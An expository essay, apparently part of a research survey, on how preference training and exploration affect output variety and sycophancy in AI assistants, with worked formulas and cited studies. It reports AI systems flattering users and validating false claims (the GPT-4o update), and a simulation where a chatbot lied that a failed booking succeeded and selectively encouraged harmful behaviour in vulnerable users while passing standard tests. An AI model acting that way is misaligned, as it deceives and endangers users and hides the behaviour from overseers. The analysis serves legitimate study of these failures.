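π(secular) / π(religious) = exp(η · log 1.5) = 1.5^η.

At η = 10 this ratio is about 58, so the religious reply has a probability of 1.7%. More ratings would not change this, because the preferences are already known.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proves the general result for two answers. The optimal policy gives each answer in proportion to its reference probability times its share of support raised to the power η. Typical weights on the KL penalty are 0.01 to 0.1, which means η between 10 and 100. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the majority answer appears this often:

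| Users who prefer the majority answer | η = 1 | η = 5 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

At η = 100, even with a 55–45 split, the minority answer appears in about one reply in 500 million. Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so these figures show which way training pushes more than how any finished assistant behaves.

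The reference model can offset the effect or add to it. At η = 10, the trained assistant gives the two replies equally often only if the reference model gives the religious reply 58 times as often as the secular one. If the reference model gives the religious reply 4% of the time, the trained assistant gives it about once in 1,400 replies.

### Whether a narrow default is a mistake

Two different populations can produce the same 60–40 split. In one, every user is nearly indifferent and picks the secular reply 60% of the time. In the other, 60% of users always want the secular reply and 40% always want the religious one. The comparisons look the same in both cases, so the fitted reward is the same. If everyone gets the secular reply, users in the first population lose little, but 40% of users in the second get a reply they don't want.

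Even in the second case, varying the replies would not please more people if the assistant couldn't tell which users wanted which reply. Always giving the secular reply suits 60% of users, while randomly giving it 60% of the time and the other reply 40% of the time suits only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Favouring the majority also filters out careless ratings. Raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and much of that disagreement is probably noise.

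Variety helps when someone can use several answers. *Diverse Preference Learning* describes a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique, but only the other works. An assistant that always tries the first technique will fail however many attempts it gets. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, a training method that preserved more variety beat standard DPO by 10% on the hardest problems when each model had 128 attempts, but standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

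A narrow default also does less harm if users can override it. When a user asks for religious comfort, the prompt is different, and the religious reply should have the higher reward. This holds only if the assistant can still give that reply on request.

### How gradient updates favour common answers

The formula for the optimal policy describes where training would end, but not how it gets there. The simplest model of the process is the *softmax gradient bandit*. The learner keeps a number θ(a) for each response and gives that response with probability proportional to exp(θ(a)). After each reward, it adjusts these numbers to raise the average reward. The expected change in θ(a) is proportional to

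π(a) · [r(a) − r̄],

where r̄ is the average reward of the current policy. The factor π(a) is there because the learner draws response a only that often.

Because each update is multiplied by the reply's current probability, training can go in the wrong direction for a while. Suppose users approve of 70% of candid replies, 60% of agreeable ones and 20% of evasive ones. The assistant starts out giving candid replies 1% of the time and the other two equally often, so the average reward is about 0.40. The update for candid replies is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, while the update for agreeable replies is 0.495 × 0.20, or about 0.1. Agreeable replies become more common at first, even though candid ones are better and every reward is accurate. Candid replies catch up only later, so developers who stopped training early would have an agreeable assistant.

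When the learner works from samples instead of exact averages, it might also stop drawing candid replies. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, analyse this risk using the *committal rate*. If the learner draws the same response every time, and the combined probability of all other responses shrinks like 1/t^α after t draws, the method's committal rate for that response is α. They prove that a method can be guaranteed to reach the best response only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior response.

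The learner can escape an inferior response only by drawing a different one. If the chance of doing so shrinks like 1/t over time, the chances sum to infinity, and the learner is certain to draw another response eventually. If the chance shrinks exponentially, the sum is finite, and the learner may never draw another.

The plain softmax gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. The *natural gradient*, which removes the factor π(a) to speed up learning, has an infinite rate. For example, if a natural-gradient learner starts with candid and agreeable replies at 50% each, rewards of exactly 0.7 and 0.6 respectively, and a step size of 1, it has about a 29% chance of giving only agreeable replies forever. In the original candour example the learner got stuck because of unlucky ratings, but here every rating is exact and chance affects only which replies the learner draws. Researchers often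 interpret PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, as a form of natural gradient. Mei and colleagues leave open how PPO's other features, or an added penalty, change the risk.

A committal rate of at most 1 is necessary but not sufficient, and their analysis assumes rewards without noise. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that the plain method reaches the best response with probability 1, even with noisy rewards and a fixed step size, as long as no two responses have the same average reward. No response's probability can fall faster than about 1/t, so every response keeps being sampled without deliberate exploration. The time needed to reach the best response depends on the rewards and the starting policy.

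The proof covers training without a KL penalty, where success means that the probability of giving the best response approaches 1. A learner that explores enough to find the majority's favourite therefore ends up with the narrowest possible output, giving the grieving users the secular reply every time.

### Is collapse built into expected reward?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim. Mode collapse is the loss of all but a few of several good answers, and many researchers blame it on poor exploration. Sinha and colleagues blame the practice of maximising average reward. With exact gradients, they show, log(π(i)/π(j)) changes at the rate

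π(i) · [r(i) − r̄] − π(j) · [r(j) − r̄].

Training reinforces an answer more strongly when it is already common, which makes it more common still. Some researchers conclude that collapse is inevitable, even among answers with equal rewards and regardless of any entropy bonus or KL penalty developers add.

The paper's own equation does not support such a general conclusion. If all rewards are equal, every bracket is zero and the probabilities don't change. The feedback loop also weakens as one answer takes over, because r̄ approaches that answer's reward and its bracket shrinks towards zero.

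Collapse does follow when good answers compete alongside a bad one. Suppose two answers have reward 1 and a third has reward 0, with starting probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. Both good answers gain on the bad one, but the more common one gains faster. When the bad answer has fallen to 1%, the good ones are at 61% and 38%. When it reaches 0.1%, they are at 73% and 27%, and the gap keeps widening even though the learner has tried all three answers and judged them correctly.

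A KL penalty prevents complete collapse because it changes the objective. At the optimum, answers with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model, so the two good answers would return to a ratio of 5 to 4. Answers with lower rewards also keep some probability if the reference model gives them any. But Sinha and colleagues are right that the penalty only partly counteracts the narrowing. At η = 10, the religious reply has a probability of just 1.7%.

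One of their experiments shows that a learner can collapse onto one solution even after it has found another that is just as good. The learner moved through a grid towards either of two goals with the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Trained using the GRPO algorithm with an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, it found both goals early on but ended up going almost only to the one with 35 paths. An assistant could similarly come to favour one kind of reply over another that earns the same reward, if the first can be worded in many more ways.

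To remedy this, they divide each reward by how often that answer appears in the current batch. This cancels the factor π, so without a KL penalty the answers' probabilities settle in proportion to their rewards. They tested the method with the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid solutions. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised the share of valid solutions the model found from 16% to 44% on causal puzzles, from 32% to 90% on spatial ones and from 9.5% to 61% on logical ones. The correction resembles an exploration bonus, but it lasts as long as an answer stays rare, whereas a bonus fades once the learner has tried the answer often enough.

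Giving answers in proportion to their reward would be hard with human preferences, because Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero. Rewards of 0.4 and 0 would give a 100–0 split between two answers. Adding 1 to both rewards would change the split to 58–42, even though the predicted choices stay the same. Developers would also have to decide which replies count as the same answer.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

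An assistant's training also includes stages that involve no reward, and these can narrow its output too. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks that ranged from mathematics and summaries to stories and contested values. All the versions descend from one base model, along three lines. The Think models reason before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, while the RL-Zero models went straight to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level:

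| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, where the model only imitates examples, so neither too little exploration nor reward maximisation can explain them. The Think line imitated about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, and a model that closely imitates a narrow set of answers will produce narrow answers too. The Instruct line began from the fine-tuned Think model and then trained on examples from more sources, which restored 40% of the lost variety on the median task. This suggests that the breadth of the examples matters, but the data also differed in other ways, and retraining a narrowed model may have its own effects.

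DPO has the same theoretical optimum as RLHF with a KL penalty, so the Instruct line's loss of 23 points is consistent with the 60–40 calculation. Some of that loss may come from the removal of poor answers, however. The Think line had little variety left to lose by then.

The reinforcement learning results are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that collapse is inevitable. This stage used rewards that a program can check, such as whether a solution is correct, and had no KL penalty. In the report's terms, η was infinite, yet the RL-Zero models kept 93% of their variety and the Think line regained a little. The one large exception was a set of school mathematics problems, on which the Instruct line lost 37% of the base model's variety during this stage. The gradient theory describes the end point of training, and these runs evidently stopped well short of it on most tasks. Rewards for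 correctness also differ from users' approval, because many different answers can earn the full reward.

In story writing, the finished Think and Instruct models beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons but lost 63% of its variety. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of that variety but won only about half the time.

### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, varied the optimisation pressure directly. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that express opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, then tested it on unseen questions, including some on two topics absent from training.

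They took three measurements. The *default* is the share of questions on which the model favours the trained side when it has no instructions. *Steerability* is the share on which it follows instructions to take either side, and *recognition* is the share on which it can identify which action expresses which side. Llama 3.1 learned one side by imitation, with these results:

| | Before training | After training |
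|---|---|---|
| Default | 50% | 100% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% |

The damage was smaller when the model answered in its own words. On a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance, its score for arguing the untrained side on request fell from 6.28 to 5.12.

With RLHF, the model favoured the trained side more often as η rose, from 52% of questions at η = 5 to 69% at η = 20 and over 90% at most settings from 50 to 1,000. These shares are less certain than those for imitation, because the RLHF models often put less than half of their probability on the two permitted answers.

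To simulate disagreement, Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on some of the training questions. At η = 1,000, the default was 92% with unanimous raters and 93% when a quarter of the labels favoured the other side, so a 25% minority had no visible effect. With a 55–45 split, it fell to 70%.

That lower figure probably reflects an inaccurate reward model. Had the rewards reflected the exact 55–45 split, the majority side would have had the higher reward on every question, and η = 1,000 would have made it nearly certain to win. But each question had only one label, and the reward models trained on these labels scored the majority side higher on only about two-thirds of unseen questions. The trained models seem to have followed these scores even when they were wrong. More ratings would make the reward models more accurate, so the majority side would win more often.

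The formula for the optimal policy doesn't fully explain the loss of steerability. It gives each prompt its own probabilities, so training on neutral questions would leave the answers to explicit instructions unchanged. A real model uses the same parameters for both, so what it learns on one kind of prompt spreads to others. The researchers largely reversed the loss by training the narrowed Llama models only to identify which action expresses which side. Steerability rose to 95%, while the default stayed at 90%. The two tasks had similar wording, which may have helped, but the result shows that developers can restore a model's ability to take the minority side on request without changing what it does by default.

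These experiments deliberately pushed models towards one side, whereas commercial training mixes many aims. They still show that a narrow default can't always be defended on the grounds that users can override it, because the training that narrows the default may also make it harder to override.

### More trials or a different objective

If an assistant gives religious comfort only 1.7% of the time, a developer can test whether too little exploration is the cause by forcing it to give a thousand such replies and collecting ratings. In the candour example, forced trials corrected a mistaken estimate, and the learner kept using candid replies afterwards. Here the ratings would confirm that 40% of users prefer the religious reply, but the assistant would go back to giving it 1.7% of the time once the forced trials ended.

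A different objective would restore the reply with no new ratings. The KL penalty does two jobs, discouraging text that the reference model finds unlikely and rewarding variety, or *entropy*. *Diverse Preference Learning* gives entropy its own weight α, which makes the optimal policy proportional to

π₀(y | x)^(1/(αη)) · exp(r(x, y) / α).

Setting α = 1/η gives the standard formula. With α = 1, the replies to grieving users return to a 60–40 split at any η, provided the reference model gives both replies equally often.

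The drawback is weaker protection against bad text. At η = 10 and α = 1, the exponent on π₀ is 0.1, so a text that the reference model produces a billion times less often than another with the same reward becomes only about eight times less likely. In experiments with a Mistral model, the output stayed mostly readable at high values of α, but its quality fell. The best results came from values between the standard setting and the one that gives proportional shares.

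Dierking and colleagues propose a more targeted change, in which developers choose how often each perspective should appear and training adds a penalty for departing from those shares. Within each perspective, the optimal policy still favours the replies with the highest rewards. With a 60–40 target and a weight of 1 on the new penalty, the secular reply would appear 68% of the time at η = 10, and never more than about 69% however high η was. They have so far tested a practical version in only two settings, where it moved the mix of perspectives closer to the target.

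Both problems can occur together. If 40% of users want the religious reply but the learner estimates only 20%, then at η = 10 the assistant gives it about once in a million replies. Exploration could correct the estimate to 40%, but the reply would still appear only about once in 59. The assistant's replies alone may therefore not show whether exploration has worked, so the developer also has to check the reward model's scores.

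## Whether sycophancy comes from too little exploration or from what is rewarded

In the candour example, users approve of candid replies more often than agreeable ones, so a greedy learner that settles on agreement has made a mistake. If the two rates are swapped, so that users approve of 70% of agreeable replies and 60% of candid ones, agreement becomes the right choice. UCB1 and Thompson sampling then give agreeable replies almost every time. Only the greedy learner sometimes stays candid, because in at least 23.5% of runs its first agreeable replies happen to get so little approval that it never gives another.

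Exploration quickly removes this accidental candour, because a method that needs fewer comparisons to learn what users like also needs fewer to learn that they like flattery. The rival explanation of sycophancy is that the learner correctly estimates what users approve of, but approval is the wrong goal. If that is what happens in practice, adding exploration will make the assistant more sycophantic.

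### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when optimising a fixed reward makes an assistant agree with false claims more often. Suppose that the reference model agrees with a false claim with probability p and otherwise corrects it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(η · r) over its agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its corrections. Under the optimal policy,

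odds of agreeing = [p / (1 − p)] × [m₁ / m₀],

so agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

If a model initially agrees with 30% of false claims, and every agreeing response has a reward 1 higher than every correction, then at η = 2 the ratio m₁/m₀ is e², or about 7.4. The odds of agreeing rise from 0.43 to 3.2, so the model agrees with 76% of false claims. The calculation assumes no error about what raters like.

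A reward gap of 1 means that raters prefer the agreeing response 73% of the time. If they prefer it only 55% of the time, the gap is 0.2, but under more optimization pressure (η = 10) the model again ends up agreeing with 76% of false claims.

The rate of agreement, p, changes in proportion to p(1 − p), which is close to zero for a model that almost never agrees with false claims. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence in the facts effectively eliminates the amplification, but this holds only under mild pressure. With a gap of 1, a model that starts by agreeing with 1% of false claims reaches 7% at η = 2 and over 99% at η = 10.

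The gap comes from raters' choices between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Raters may favour agreement because it sounds supportive, or because they share the user's false belief. The second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that assistants become more sycophantic when trained on feedback from people rating replies to their own prompts than on feedback from independent annotators. They have not tested this, but thumbs-up buttons do collect users' ratings of replies to their own prompts.

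One study tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the assistant's first answer. For each question, public reward models scored 64 generated responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The corrections scored higher on the rest, so more optimisation should make an assistant more truthful on those prompts.

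They checked this prediction with *best-of-N* selection, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest. For example, if a model agrees 30% of the time and agreeing responses always score higher, the selected response agrees with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% at N = 4. If corrections always score higher, the probability is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Raising N both widens the search and strengthens the selection, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But it does show that trying more responses can raise or lower sycophancy, depending on the reward.

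The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false claim, without changing exploration. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from growing is (1/η) · log(m₁/m₀). In the example this equals 1, which cancels the reward gap and returns the rate of sycophancy to 30%. The penalty does not reduce the sycophancy that was there at the start, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims during training.

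### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a live product partly tests the two explanations. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began fully reverting to an earlier version the next day.

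The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how a small shift can tip the balance. Suppose that the primary signal scores corrections 1 higher than agreement, that thumbs ratings score agreement 2 higher than corrections, and that thumbs have weight w and the primary signal 1 − w. The combined reward gap in favour of agreement is then

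2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1.

At η = 10, a model that starts at 30% agreement falls to 14% if w is 0.3 and rises to 76% if w is 0.4.

OpenAI tested the sycophantic version on users before releasing it. The *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different recipes. They kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in A/B tests. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

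The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, whose judgement was not part of the reward, warned that the model HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to launch HH because users who had tried it liked it.

This is hard to explain as a failure to explore. OpenAI tested HH against other versions on live traffic, and HH won on the measures OpenAI used. A larger test with the same measures would probably have made the company more confident in its choice.

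Too little exploration may still be part of the explanation, because the A/B tests could compare only versions that had been built. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the version OpenAI went back to, was among those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. If every version tested was too sycophantic, the tests could not show whether users would have preferred a more candid one.

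OpenAI later ran something close to a test of that alternative. In August 2025 it made GPT-5, which validated users less and resisted delusional thinking more, the default model. Some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. If users had liked candour and OpenAI had just failed to offer it, approval should have risen once many of them used a less flattering model. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and a model can sound colder without correcting users more.

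The public reaction to HH also shows that later opinion can differ from A/B test results. ChatGPT's most vocal users complained within days, and one got the model to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Those users may not have been typical, or people may enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions change over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a change to the reward.

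### Training that finds the users who can be manipulated

Half a year before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simulation how training on thumbs ratings can produce such behaviour. The experiment started from a safety-trained version of Llama 3. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made replies like the well-rated ones more likely.

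The simulated users rewarded some harmful replies. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something destructive, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that encouraged them. In another, the chatbot's tool for booking tickets failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users reacted badly when the chatbot mentioned the error, and it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

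In a further experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In bandit terms, this is a contextual policy that has found the best arm for each kind of user. Such a policy is hard to notice in overall statistics. If manipulation raised approval among those users from 20% to 90%, average approval would rise by only 1.4 percentage points. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

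The training method explored only through random variation in the model's replies. The model began with mostly harmless behaviour, and its safety training discouraged the replies with the highest reward, but it still found them within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues expect better exploration to make manipulation more effective. They did not test this directly, but the result of one attempted remedy also suggests it. When they used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Random variation was enough to find this second well-rated tactic after the first was blocked.

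Williams and colleagues designed these simulated users to reward harm, so the simulation can't show how common such users are. It shows only that if a small, recognisable group gives this kind of feedback, ordinary sampling is enough for a model to learn to exploit that group.

### How much users prefer agreement

In experiments, people prefer agreeable assistants, but only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used instructions to create different versions of one language model. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement, two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and a baseline had no special instructions. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. The table shows some of their average ratings, on a five-point scale, alongside the model's accuracy on a separate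 test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 4.41 | 4.26 |

The strongly sycophantic version kept only 8.7% accuracy under pressure, and neither sycophantic version had significantly better ratings than the baseline. Approval therefore seems to rise from a candid assistant to an ordinary one and then level off. But with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small advantage for stronger flattery, which under high optimisation pressure is enough for training to favour it. Accuracy and approval also come from different tasks, so the participants did not knowingly choose wrong answers.

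In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants for personal advice, in random order. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which assistant they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that affirmed their views, compared with 33% expected by chance. These participants were more likely than those who chose another assistant to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

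Ratings from a live product are consistent with these experiments. *Who's in Charge?* found that, among Claude users who gave feedback, potentially disempowering conversations had above-average thumbs-up rates. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism in conversations where the risk was to users' beliefs. These figures compare different conversations and different people, so they don't show that validation caused the approval.

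### What the preference datasets reward

Most developers train on annotators' comparisons, which show a weaker preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public datasets of human choices, using a language model to grade how far each response validated the user's claim, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

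| Dataset | Who judged | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they wrote the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Much of this preference is harmless. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the gap was over 14 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, which an assistant should confirm. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally prefer agreement.

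A weak preference can still have a large effect after optimisation. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. If a reward model turned those shares directly into a reward for agreeing with false claims, a model that started at 30% agreement would reach about 94% at η = 10 with the first two datasets and 54% with the third. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes the reward model cannot distinguish valid claims from invalid ones. If it could, it would learn much of the preference as a preference for being right. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out, a dataset full of valid claims may teach a general association between agreement and reward.

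They did not train models on these datasets, but in a second experiment they changed only the reward. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using a language model as the judge, and gave the judge a different grading guide in each run. Each guide was written to promote or suppress a value such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony. Another language model wrote the guides from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness guide included an instruction to reward responses that "validate their views".

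After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the guide promoted the value and 36.9% when the guide suppressed it. The rate was higher with promotion for all 20 values. The difference grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. Both runs in each pair used the same starting model, prompts and sampling method, so differences in exploration at the start can't explain the result.

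But the effect is small, and the researchers chose these values because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. A model trained with a neutral grading guide agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so most of the sycophancy in this experiment did not depend on the guide.

### Sycophancy before preference training

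If a neutral reward leaves that much sycophancy in place, some of it must come from earlier in training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open model families whose developers publish a version from each training stage. Their three tests measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it, how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated, and how often, in personal matters, it validates users, avoids being direct or accepts their framing. The table gives each sycophancy score before and after preference training (DPO or a similar method).

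| Model | Abandons correct answers | Sides with opinions | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning generally brought the largest single increase in social sycophancy, with scores rising from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% in the fine-tuned ones. All three base models also sided with users' opinions roughly 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

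As with OLMo 3's loss of variety, neither too little exploration nor the pursuit of approval can directly explain what a model learns by imitating examples. Early luck is also an unlikely cause, because all three families lean the same way. The largest rise in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came in a final stage that used rewards a program can check, which is especially hard to explain by human approval.

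Human approval may still have influenced the open models through their fine-tuning examples. Other language models generated a sizable part of those examples, and they had already gone through preference training. If that training had made them agreeable, the open models could have learned the same behavior from the examples without being trained on ratings. Yang and colleagues cannot measure this influence because the developers of the earlier models do not publish how they trained them.

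These findings are compatible with the amplification condition. Shapira and colleagues take the starting rate p as given and ask whether optimisation raises or lowers it. The answer depends on the reward, so datasets that favour agreement to different degrees should produce a mixture of increases and decreases. A high starting rate also leaves little room for growth. SmolLM3 already sided with users' opinions 91.8% of the time before preference training, so doubling the odds would have added only four percentage points.

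The findings also don't rule out that learning from live feedback makes products sycophantic. The three open models are small, with at most eight billion parameters, and were trained on fixed collections of comparisons. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, by contrast, came from people judging replies to their own prompts, which is where Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias. A live assistant may also have a good deal of information about the person who will rate it, whereas a model trained on annotators' choices usually has none about them and can only learn what works on average. A company that repeatedly updates its assistant on user ratings also renews the pressure to please raters with each update.

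### The best case for exploration

The exploration account is strongest if users would prefer some kind of correction to flattery but the assistant hardly ever writes it. Suppose that the reference model agrees with 30% of false claims and corrects the rest, and that one correction in a hundred is unusually tactful. Suppose also that the true rewards are 0 for a blunt correction, 1 for agreement and 2 for a tactful correction. If the reward model has these values right, agreement falls to 22% at η = 5 and 0.2% at η = 10, because tactful corrections replace it.

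But only about 3% of sets of four candidates would contain a tactful correction. If raters never see one, the reward model may give it a score of 0, like any other correction. Agreement then rises to 98% at η = 5. In this case, more varied candidates would eliminate the sycophancy without changing the raters or the objective.

The user studies come close to testing whether such corrections exist, but they leave the question open. Naveed and Fain told their objective assistant to stay respectful, but participants still rated it lowest for respect. Their mildly sycophantic version was warm and could raise concerns gently, but its accuracy under pressure was only 44.7%. None of the four versions was designed to be both warm and firm, and Naveed and Fain say they cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their three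 assistants the same instructions on tone, which makes tone a less likely explanation for their result. But to keep the neutral assistant neutral, they also removed validating language from its replies, so it could not sympathise with users while disagreeing with them.

Search helps when the reward is for truth. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a method that searches over a model's reasoning steps and then trains the model on the results. It improved the accuracy of three open models by between 31.9% and 46.4% over a sycophantic baseline, and methods based on search or reinforcement learning did better than imitation. Just asking the models to reason step by step sometimes made sycophancy worse. This supports exploration as a way to find good corrections, but those corrections have to be rewarded.

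Users might also approve of a correction only later, once they have seen that it was right. Immediate ratings would miss this, and collecting more of them would not help. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for such a reversal by assigning people to one of their assistants for 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, so that uncritical support could do real harm. The sycophantic assistant's helpfulness ratings stayed higher throughout, and its users felt increasingly understood. By the end, they were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contacts than users of the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but this did not turn them against the assistant.

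Three weeks may be too short for bad advice to show its effects. Some users in *Who's in Charge?* regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, but most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated still held those beliefs. Those users would still favour validation in later ratings.

The three preference datasets seem to offer some support for the exploration explanation, since Community Alignment has the most varied candidates and by far the smallest preference for agreement. Zhang and colleagues built it with negatively correlated sampling, so its annotators may have had better alternatives to flattery. But its annotators and instructions also differ from those of the other datasets. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of the user, and Chatbot Arena's voters judged answers to their own questions, while Community Alignment was designed to record diverse values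 across countries. Its candidates also did not vary much in agreeableness, since the two responses were equally agreeable in 70% of its comparisons. A fairer test would give the same annotators the same false claims under the same instructions, and change only whether the candidates include a warm, firm correction.

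## Learning what one user wants

An assistant that knew which grieving users wanted religious comfort could give each of them the right reply, including the minority in the 60–40 split. Products attempt this with *memory*, which stores a profile of the user, notes or past conversations and adds them to the prompt. Only this context differs between users, while the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Memory works only if the model can still give the less common reply when the context calls for it, and training it to favour one reply can damage that ability.

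### How little one user's ratings reveal

At the rate Meta's users give hearts, someone who receives 20 replies a day reacts once every 50 days, or about seven times a year. Telling 70% approval of one style from 60% approval of another takes about 350 ratings of each, which this user would need about 96 years to supply. One person's tastes may be more clear-cut than a crowd's average. If someone approves of 90% of candid replies and 50% of agreeable ones, about 17 ratings of each are enough, but collecting them would still take nearly five years.

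The shortage also makes exploration harder to justify. Suppose an assistant has established that a user approves of 60% of agreeable replies. It assigns a 40% probability to the user approving of 90% of candid replies, and a 60% probability to the user approving of only 30%. Its expected approval rate for candid replies is therefore 54%, six percentage points lower than for agreeable ones. One approval of a candid reply would raise that estimate to 70%, enough for the assistant to switch styles, and one disapproval would end the trial.

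If the user rates every reply, the assistant recovers the approvals it loses in this trial within two further replies. If the user rates one in a thousand, the assistant has to give about a thousand candid replies to get a single rating. It loses 60 approvals in the process and needs about 1,100 more replies to recover them. At 20 replies a day, the user would have to stay for three and a half months before the assistant made up the loss.

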